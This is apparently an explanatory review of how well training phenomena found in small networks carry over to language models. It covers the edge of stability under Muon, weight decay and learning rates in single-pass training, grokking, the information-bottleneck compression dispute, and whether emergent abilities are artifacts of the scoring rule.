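Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with an update that moves the weights about equally far in all of the gradient's principal directions. In plain gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, three things happen together at the stability limit: the curvature equals 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step leaves the loss unchanged, and each step exactly reverses the previous one. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured each of these separately in language models, mostly using Muon without its usual momentum. The paper studied stability, not Muon's reported speed advantage.

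In a model of 130 million parameters, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon approached 2/η at all four values of the learning rate η tested. The curvature along Muon's actual steps was much lower and settled near 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible first-order improvement that remains under minibatch noise. At that curvature, a step leaves the expected loss unchanged. Successive steps were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.048 and −0.032, whereas exact reversal would give −1. With momentum of 0.95, the median was 0.712, so successive steps pointed in broadly the same direction.

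Runs at 1 billion parameters also stayed near the balance point, where the loss is not expected to change, without reversing their steps. Chen and colleagues reported the adapted sharpness only for the 130-million-parameter model. They also doubled that model's learning rate partway through training. This initially raised the expected loss, but the run finished with a lower validation loss than the unchanged run, so the balance point does not mark the highest useful learning rate.

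### Could the claim have failed?

Researchers have had to change the measured quantity for almost every change in the training method.

| Training method | Quantity near the limit | Limit | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | small networks |
| Full-batch Adam, β₁ = 0.9 | preconditioned sharpness | 38/η | image networks |
| SGD | batch sharpness | 2/η | image networks |
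| SGD with momentum, small batches | batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | image networks |
| AdamW on minibatches | learning rate at which the local quadratic explodes | the learning rate in use | language models up to 787 million parameters |
| Muon without momentum | sharpness adapted to Muon | 2/η | language model of 130 million parameters |

If researchers can keep trying new quantities until one matches the limit, no experiment can refute the claim. Changing the settings during training guards against this, because a quantity that just happened to sit at 2/η would not predict when the loss spikes. The simulations by Cai and colleagues also help, because they do not depend on choosing one measure of curvature and they showed no edge with small batches or after large cuts in the learning rate.

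The claim that curvature often adjusts to the learning rate η has transferred to language models of several hundred million parameters. However, full-batch sharpness does not settle at the original value of 2/η in minibatch training, and momentum can have the opposite effect from the one it has in full-batch training. At 7 billion parameters, researchers have measured rising curvature but have not yet located the stability limit.

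## Do results from many passes over the data hold for a single pass?

The small image networks in these experiments were usually trained on every image many times, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its pretraining text once. Repetition leads to overfitting, in which a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Much of the advice from small experiments works by reducing overfitting, and there is little overfitting to reduce when almost every example is new.

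### Two parts of the test error

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, splits the test error in two:

test error = training error + (test error − training error)

The part in brackets is the generalization gap. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit a small dataset can push its training error almost to zero, and the gap then makes up nearly all of its test error. Regularization usually raises training error, but it lowers test error when it shrinks the gap by more than that increase.

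In a single pass, the gap between training and test loss stays close to zero. The loss on each fresh batch is measured before the model trains on it, so it is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Xiao plotted both losses for language models that differed by a factor of 500 in size and 250,000 in compute, and the two curves stayed together. To improve such a model, a developer has to lower the training loss.

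Xiao then tried L2 regularization in both settings. It adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Removing the penalty from ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, raised training accuracy from about 0.807 to 0.856 but cut test accuracy from 0.764 to 0.703. The penalty had lowered training accuracy by about 5 percentage points and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 11. In a language model with 151 million parameters, adding the penalty lowered the test loss only from 2.980 to 2.975. Xiao trained one model per setting, so a difference that small could be chance.

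### Why weight decay still helps

The same language model reached 2.952 with weight decay and no L2 penalty, a clearer improvement. In plain gradient descent the two methods are identical. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² adds λw to the gradient, so each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. But Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running averages as the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which skips that division and shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

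D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, studied why weight decay improves a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters. The generalization gap was close to zero even without weight decay, so the improvement could not come from closing it. They proposed that weight decay raises the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so they turn a small weight vector more than a large one. A step of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 0.01 radians, and one of length 5 by about 0.02. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step changes their direction more. This adds noise early in training, when the loss is higher than without weight decay, but the model makes more progress and finishes with a lower loss once the learning rate has fallen.

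To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without weight decay, using a learning-rate schedule chosen to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with weight decay. The loss curves matched throughout, but only with 32-bit arithmetic. The run without weight decay diverged in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that is standard for large language models. In another test, with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged, while weight decay kept training stable.

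D'Angelo and colleagues found that an L2 penalty lowered the training loss much as decoupled weight decay did, whereas Xiao saw almost no benefit. Xiao used a small penalty, which may explain the difference.

D'Angelo and colleagues also question the textbook account for image networks. Some of their runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm (the overall size of the weights) but different test errors, depending on the learning rate. They argue that weight decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, so minibatch noise persists, and that this noise regularizes the network. Weight decay would then still narrow the gap between training and test error, but less directly.

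In another experiment, they trained an image network for five million steps on subsets of CIFAR-5m, from 10,000 images seen 500 times to five million seen once. Weight decay helped at both ends. The recommendation to use weight decay therefore transfers to single-pass training, but the explanation that it prevents overfitting does not.

### Learning rates and gradient noise

Practitioners often set the learning rate for image networks close to the highest value at which training stays stable, because networks trained at high rates tend to generalize better. Xiao reproduced this with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In language models, the best learning rate was far below the stability limit. That remained true when Xiao changed the optimizer, removed weight decay or learning-rate warm-up and decay, or varied the batch size and model size.

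Small batches are also thought to help models do better on new data, and a common explanation is that their gradient noise steers training towards flatter solutions. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared batch sizes in repeated and single-pass training, using image networks and a small GPT-2 model. With repeated data, large-batch runs improved faster at first but then stalled, and the small-batch runs overtook them. In a single pass, large batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. One image experiment only approximated a single pass, with ten passes over randomly altered ImageNet pictures.

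Small batches might still have led to a different kind of solution. To check, Vyas and colleagues switched some single-pass runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used large batches from the start. The noise from small batches seems to have slowed training without changing the kind of solution it reached.

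When Xiao fixed the total number of tokens, models with 19 and 151 million parameters reached their lowest loss at an intermediate batch size. Xiao leaves the reason open, but part of it is probably that large batches allow fewer steps from the same tokens, and small batches make each step too noisy.

### Grokking takes repetition to an extreme

Power and colleagues saw the longest delay between fitting and generalizing in a run on division modulo 97. They trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 possible equations, presenting each number as an unrelated symbol. At their usual batch size of 512, a million steps amount to about 110,000 passes over the training set. The network showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and its loss on the held-back equations rose for most of that time.

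The delay before generalization depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of all equations in the training set, cutting that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, a five-point cut would make it roughly five to eight times longer. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-back equations tended to rise together. More data therefore shortens the delay even when training still makes many passes over it.

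### Explanations based on the size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed grokking to the weight norm. Plotted against the norm, training loss typically looked like an L and test loss like a U. Networks with large weights can fit the training examples, but only networks with a norm in a middle range also do well on new ones. A network that starts with large weights fits its data quickly, then generalizes once weight decay has reduced the norm.

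The delay is long because weight decay shrinks the weights slowly. Once the training loss is near zero, almost nothing else is changing the weights, and weight decay multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Halving the weights takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps, which is roughly 690 steps when η is 0.001 and λ is 1, and 6,900 when λ is 0.1.

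Liu and colleagues used the idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. But a small norm cannot be a general requirement. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay grokked while its weight norm was increasing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the norm and late generalization as still unclear.

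### Leaving the lazy regime late

Kumar and colleagues proposed that a grokking network first fits its data in the lazy regime and learns useful features only later. On this account, large initial weights matter because they are one way to make training lazy. The account requires that the initial features suit the task badly, that the network start out lazy, and that the training set be large enough for the network to generalize eventually but too small for it to do so at once.

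A regression problem shows why the size of the training set matters. The inputs have D components, and the target is the square of one fixed weighted sum of them:

y = ½(β · x)²

A network with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this target, but a network that learns features can find the direction β from a number proportional to D. When the number of examples is between those two amounts, the lazy solution, which keeps the features fixed, fits the training data but fails on new data. A network whose features change can find a better solution.

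Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, as in the one-neuron example earlier. The delay grew longer with a larger constant and disappeared with a small one. Changing only the constant also eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a result of poor initialization, and lists smaller initial weights and larger targets among the remedies.

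Weight decay can still contribute. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one. In this analysis, weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift.

### When rounding errors stop training

The lazy account doesn't explain why many networks need weight decay to generalize at all. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this need to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns a network's output scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

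If there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Doubling the lead from 10 to 20 cuts the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.000000002 without changing the prediction. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, and Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients point largely in that direction. At a lead of 17, e^(−17) is so small that adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class are both zero. When this happens on enough examples, the network stops improving.

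They tested the explanation by changing the training setup. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the failure and allowed more generalization, while using 16-bit numbers caused it sooner. Replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function produced grokking without regularization, even as the weight norm rose. An optimizer that removed the part of each gradient pointing along the current weights eliminated the delay, and one transformer reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. Encoding each input number as 14 binary digits, which makes memorizing harder, also eliminated the delay.

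This explanation applies only when a network is trained with a softmax loss and limited numerical precision, well past the point where it has fitted its data. A squared-error loss avoids this problem because scores that overshoot the target raise the loss, which is why Kumar and colleagues could see grokking without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains an important part of the delay in generalization, and they add a reason why a network may never leave the lazy regime without help.

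Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors stop training earlier when the dataset is smaller, sometimes before test accuracy has improved at all. This may explain why Power and colleagues, who trained on half of the possible examples, saw grokking without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30%, did not.

All of these explanations involve a network that fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In a single pass over fresh data, each example is new when the model trains on it, so the model cannot do well on training examples without also doing well on new ones. Kumar and colleagues state that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training and test loss then coincide. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier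 models. They note that researchers had produced it outside algorithmic tasks only by greatly inflating the initial weights, and they see its main value as a test for broader theories.

### A claim of grokking in language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report what they call local grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that saw its pretraining data about once. They found delays in particular groups of data rather than a single late jump across all tasks, and their definitions differ from those in the small experiments.

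Li and colleagues counted a training passage as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. They measured generalization by each checkpoint's accuracy on benchmark questions after light fine-tuning to follow instructions. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four domains, including mathematics and code. They grouped the training passages by when their loss settled and the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they show, benchmark accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off.

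Some of that pattern comes from how the questions and passages were selected. If researchers group questions by the checkpoint from which the answers stay correct, accuracy in each group will rise sharply at that checkpoint whatever the cause. Li and colleagues also concentrated on passages whose loss settled early, so the paired jump was more likely to come afterwards.

The definition of memorization is a larger problem, because in single-pass training the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have called it generalization. Moreover, the training and test examples in the original experiments came from the same task, so a gap in performance between them was evidence of overfitting. But predicting the next token and answering a mathematics question are different tasks, and a model can improve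 at one before the other without overfitting. A closer test would compare each training group with similar text that the model had never seen.

OLMoE was also trained on new text between checkpoints, whereas a grokking network improves without any new data. OLMoE may therefore have got better at answering mathematics questions because of the new text.

The study's measurements of the model's internals are more informative. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. After the loss on a set of passages had settled, the routes that different passages took through the model became more alike, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark results. The model evidently kept changing how it processed the passages after its loss on them had settled. This is a useful finding about pretraining, but it is a different phenomenon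 from the one Power and colleagues named grokking.

### Repeated data returns

Developers can train in a single pass only while they have enough text, and that may not last. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. To study how a developer with plenty of compute should train on a fixed amount of data, they limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text.

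The usual recipe, with a weight decay of 0.1, overfitted. Repeating the data lowered the loss at first and then raised it. Increasing the model size eventually raised the loss too. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. They then tuned weight decay together with those two settings.

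| Parameters | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. Theories of regression with more parameters than data had predicted this effect from optimally tuned regularization. The comparison runs also had tuned learning rates, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gain. The best weight decays were 8 to 32 times the usual value, similar to the value of 1 common in the modular-arithmetic experiments. Strong weight decay also helped language models when data was scarce, though it had looked like a peculiarity of tiny datasets.

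Kim and colleagues fitted the losses with

L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and it can never go below 3.43. Averaging the output scores of several separately trained models did better. Three models of 300 million parameters already beat 3.43, and the estimated limit for a very large number of them was 3.34. Retuning lowered that limit to 3.27, with more passes and less weight decay for each model. The best regularization for a single model was therefore too strong for a member of a group.

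Kim and colleagues estimate that combining larger models with averaging matched the usual recipe trained on about five times as much data. They got that figure by fitting results from a few model sizes and extrapolating to unlimited size. They also predict that the advantage will persist with larger datasets, but their 200 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions in a large pretraining run.

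Changes to a model's architecture can act as regularization too. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times to gain depth without extra parameters. When they trained for ten passes over 100 million tokens, more loops reduced overfitting. By increasing the number of loops, they matched the best loss of an unlooped transformer with tuned weight decay, using 2.2 times less compute.

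Reusing the same weights was a slight disadvantage in single-pass training. Chen and colleagues deepened models partway through training by adding either loops or blocks with their own weights. With the same compute, the added loops gave a 1.36-fold saving over a standard transformer, compared with 1.55-fold for the separate blocks. Sharing weights limits how much a model can store, which helps if the model would otherwise overfit but slightly hurts performance if it wouldn't.

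A return to repeated data is less likely to bring back grokking. The best runs by Kim and colleagues made 8 or 16 passes over the text, and their models' loss on new text began to rise when they repeated the data too often. The longest run by Power and colleagues made thousands of times as many passes.

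## When does the measurement create the finding?

The edge of stability and grokking depend on the training regime, but both occur in the small networks where researchers first observed them. Other findings come from the way researchers measure a network. They reduce what the network does to a number, which can jump or fall while nothing comparable happens inside the network. The finding disappears when they apply a different measure to the same network.

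### The claim that networks compress their inputs

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to sort patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. They tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the correct label. During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the layers lost information about the input, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call compression.

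Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, a bold claim to draw from networks with at most 12 neurons per layer. They attributed the compression to gradient noise. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient became small compared with its variation between minibatches. They argued that from then on the noise moves the weights almost at random, and that this movement erases details of the input that the task does not need.

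They saw the same two phases on a second artificial task but cautioned that larger problems still needed checking. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they measured the gradient noise but not the information.

### What bins do to mutual information

The entropy of a variable T, in bits, is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of the value t. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is

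I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows X. An ordinary network adds no randomness of its own, so the input completely determines the activations. If T has a limited number of possible values, H(T|X) is then zero and the mutual information equals H(T).

Activations, however, are continuous. If the inputs also vary continuously and the activations change with them, an exact activation usually determines the input to unlimited precision, so the mutual information between them is infinite. With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information is finite but usually stays constant during training. The task had 4,096 possible patterns, so as long as each one produces different activations, the mutual information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits both before and after training.

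To get a measure of information that changes, researchers divide the range of each neuron's output into intervals, called bins, and record only which bin each output lands in. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The measured information falls whenever more inputs land in the same bins. But each layer passes its exact activations to the next, not the binned values.

A single neuron with output f(wx) shows what can go wrong. The input x takes eight equally likely values, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1. The bins are 0.5 wide, and each includes its lower edge. The function f is either tanh or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

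| Weight w | tanh, binned | tanh, exact | ReLU, binned | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1.3 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With tanh and a weight of 0.1, every output is close to zero, so the bins show only the sign of x. At a weight of 1, the outputs spread evenly over four bins. At 10, every output is within 0.014 of −1 or 1, and the bins again show only the sign. The eight outputs still differ from one another, so the neuron has lost no information about x.

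ReLU loses information because it maps all four negative inputs to zero, but it loses the same amount at every positive weight. Its binned estimate of information only rises as the weight grows, because the positive outputs spread out with no upper limit.

Weights often grow during training, so a tanh neuron can produce a rise and a fall in binned information without discarding anything. The fall also depends on how the bins are spaced. If they are spaced evenly in wx, before applying tanh, the binned information for the same neuron and three weights rises from 1 to 2.25 to 3 bits.

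### Replacing tanh, the noise and the bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result with the original code, then switched the hidden layers to ReLU. With 100 bins, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Both networks did well on test data. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that only the last layer of the ReLU network compressed, and that layer used sigmoid, which flattens at both ends as tanh does.

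To test whether minibatch noise causes compression, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues trained tanh networks on full batches. These networks compressed about as much as those trained with minibatches. In ReLU networks, the average gradient also became small relative to its variation, but the networks did not compress.

The link between compression and generalization was no stronger. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while compressing. Of two deep linear networks that did not compress, one generalized well and the other overfitted. The researchers could calculate the information exactly for linear networks, but they had to assume a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer.

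They then kept the tanh network and changed the bins. When they spaced the bins evenly before the tanh function, as in the 1, 2.25 and 3 bits above, most layers no longer compressed. When they used the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, next to the output, lost information near the end, once tanh outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that different values rounded to the same number.

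Part of the original idea survived in a different form. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. Total information about the input rose, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose early and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still learning the useful inputs, not in a later phase.

### Why the estimators disagreed

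The dispute began during peer review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, the original authors replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. The critics then added two estimators that do not use bins, one that places a small Gaussian cloud around each activation and one that uses distances between neighbouring activations. They found no compression in ReLU networks with either estimator.

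The results also changed with the estimator. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and found compression in some ReLU runs, but no distinct phases in the average over 50 runs. Networks using ELU, Swish or a centred version of softplus also compressed on average, though less than those using tanh. None of these three functions flattens at both ends, so saturation is not the only thing that can lower an estimate.

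Lorenzen and colleagues summarize a 2020 review by Geiger in which six studies observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the negative studies, which was on infinitely wide networks.

One solution is to study networks in which mutual information is finite and can change. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to the hidden layers as part of the network's operation, which makes nearby activations hard to distinguish. These networks did compress, because the activations for different inputs clustered together.

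The original measurements are better interpreted as evidence of clustering. When a tanh neuron saturates, its outputs gather into two groups. The binned estimate detects this real change in the network, but in a network without noise, the clustering is not a loss of information. A claim about clustering could have held up more easily than a claim about forgetting when the estimator changed.

### An exact measurement

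Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for an estimate by building the bins into the network. They trained 8-bit networks, which round every activation to one of 256 values. The next layer receives only the rounded value, so the network also loses any information that rounding removes.

On the original task, the output layer first gained and then lost information about the input, whether the hidden layers used tanh or ReLU. In the tanh network, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones hardly changed. None of the hidden layers compressed in the ReLU network. The result supports the critics on ReLU, but it also shows that not all of the compression in the tanh network was an artifact of binning.

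A ReLU network trained on MNIST, with hidden layers that narrowed from 16 neurons to 2, showed slight compression but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training. Even with 8-bit activations, a layer with many neurons has so many possible states that different inputs almost never share one.

This is a serious obstacle to transfer. A large language model has thousands of neurons per layer and usually more than 8 bits of precision, so an exact measurement would probably show a constant. Any fall in the measured value in a large model has to come from a coarser measurement, and what the fall means depends on what that measurement leaves out.

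### Two phases in a 7-billion-parameter model

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports the two phases in large language models, using published checkpoints of OLMo2 7B. Early in pretraining, the model's internal vectors gained information about the text that followed. Once the loss had begun to level off, the vectors lost information about the text that came before. OLMo2 32B behaved the same way.

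Their estimator replaces hard bins with soft ones. For each token, it takes the vector at each layer and scales it to length 1. It then compares the vector with 100 randomly chosen directions and converts the 100 similarities into weights that add up to 1. Averaging the weights over all tokens gives a distribution H can be applied to. The estimated information about the input is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

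where Z stands for the soft assignments and X for the current token or a context of up to four tokens. Conklin and colleagues divide each entropy by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average over layers. They define information about the output in the same way, using the tokens that follow.

The vectors all have the same length, so they cannot appear to compress just by growing, as the tanh neuron did. The two-phase pattern still appeared when Conklin and colleagues used 50 directions instead of 100, and when they ran the model on two other collections of text. These checks rule out some simple artifacts.

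The estimator still ignores the length of every vector. It also reduces each vector of several thousand numbers to 100 similarities, so differences that barely change those similarities have little effect on the estimate. If the vectors all turned towards a common direction, they would be clustering again, this time in direction instead of in the output of a neuron, and the measured information could fall even though every vector remained different from the others.

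The short contexts matter more. Each vector can depend on up to 512 tokens, and X contains at most four of them. Suppose the vector for "bank" is nearly the same in every sentence early in training, and the model later learns to separate river banks from financial ones. The vectors for "bank" then spread over more directions, which raises H(Z|X). Unless H(Z) rises by as much, the measured information about the token falls, even though the model has learned to use more of its input. Other results in the same study fit this reading. Across 47 models, those with a smaller share of information about single tokens and a larger share about the surrounding few did better on benchmarks.

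### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues also conclude that pretraining approaches optimal compression. In information bottleneck theory, a representation is optimal if it carries the least possible information about the input for a given amount of information about the output. Calculating that limit for a full vocabulary was impractical, so they used a simpler bound, on which the two amounts are equal. They acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter. "Optimal" here therefore means that the ratio of information about the output to information about the input is close to 1.

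Rare contexts alone can push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token context in the sample occurred only once, H(Z|X) would be the average entropy of a single vector's soft assignment, and the same would hold for the following four tokens. The two amounts of information would then be equal, so the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model, trained or not. Conklin and colleagues consider their four-token estimates noisy for this reason and rely mainly on contexts of one to three tokens. But longer contexts are always rarer, so some of the apparent improvement with context length could come from the sample.

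The role of size is also uncertain. OLMo2 1B completed the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the bound, and Conklin and colleagues infer that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. But in their appendix, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding at the end of training. They suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text, and that OLMo2 1B had seen more than a model of its size could compress.

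| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | about 43 | not reached |
| Pythia 1.4B | about 210 | compression |
| OLMo2 7B | about 570 | compression |
| OLMo2 1B | about 4,000 | drift away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | some compression, but not close to the bound |

The table is consistent with their suggestion that compression needs enough data but not too much for the model's size. It covers only five models from three families, though, and the explanation came after the results. Training models of one size on different amounts of the same text would test that explanation.

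These results revive only part of the 2017 claim. Estimated information does rise and then fall in some large models, which the critics' experiments gave little reason to expect. But the quantity being estimated is different, and nobody has shown that gradient noise causes the fall. Models trained in a single pass over the data also barely overfit, so they can't need compression to prevent it. The ratio correlated with benchmark scores at 0.52 across the 47 models, so it may be a useful measurement, but a correlation between finished models does not show that compression improved them.

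### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A scoring rule, like an estimator, can create a finding. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near zero or at chance and larger ones did far better. It called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If many abilities emerge this way, toy models are of little use for studying them.

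Many of these tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
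| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from five to two but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the average from two to 0.5 and adds 49 points. A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily therefore seems to make little progress for a long time and then to improve rapidly.

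Small test sets make the early part look even flatter. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model answers about one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model with no ability at all.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above zero on the original all-or-nothing measure. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct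 option first.

Wei objected in 2023 that people want exact answers for many tasks, and that a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not restore the claim of unpredictability, because a researcher who knows the per-token accuracy can often calculate when exact answers will become common. Raising per-token accuracy to the tenth power gives only a rough estimate for a ten-token answer, since the tokens in a real answer are not independent. Predicting benchmark scores from small runs has further difficulties.

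### Thresholds that survive a smooth metric

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared their benchmark scores with their pretraining loss. On several benchmarks, including MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge), models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

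They then rescored the multiple-choice answers with the probability given to the correct option, and with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both scores change continuously with the model's probabilities, but the threshold remained, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain the sudden improvement on these tasks. When they plotted performance against loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve, so the threshold was not a fixed number of parameters.

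An average can stay flat while its parts change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) divided questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions first rose and then fell, while performance on hard ones first fell and then rose. The two trends initially cancelled out, and overall performance began to climb when performance on the easy questions started improving again. Separating the questions revealed this change, which a smooth scoring rule would not have done.

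The answer to the dispute thus depends on the task. For multi-digit arithmetic, much of the jump came from the scoring rule. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models' answers did change at a particular level of loss, and nobody could have seen the change in models that had not reached that level.

### How to expose an artifact

Changing the estimator is informative only if the new one makes different assumptions. Estimators based on bins, Gaussian clouds and neighbour distances all indicated that tanh networks compress, but all three assume that a given difference in activation matters equally wherever it occurs. Moving the bins removed that assumption, and most of the measured compression disappeared.

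Dividing one layer's weights in a linear network by ten and multiplying the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues pointed out that this rescaling still changes an estimate of mutual information that assumes a fixed amount of noise. Any explanation of generalization that relies on such an estimate would therefore give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

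Researchers can test whether a scoring rule created a jump in performance by rescoring the model's saved answers, which requires no new training. If the jump vanishes under partial credit, it came at least partly from the original rule. Researchers should choose the alternative rule in advance, because among dozens of rules, some will make almost any curve look smooth. They should check grokking the same way, since accuracy can stay flat while the loss or the network's internal workings change.

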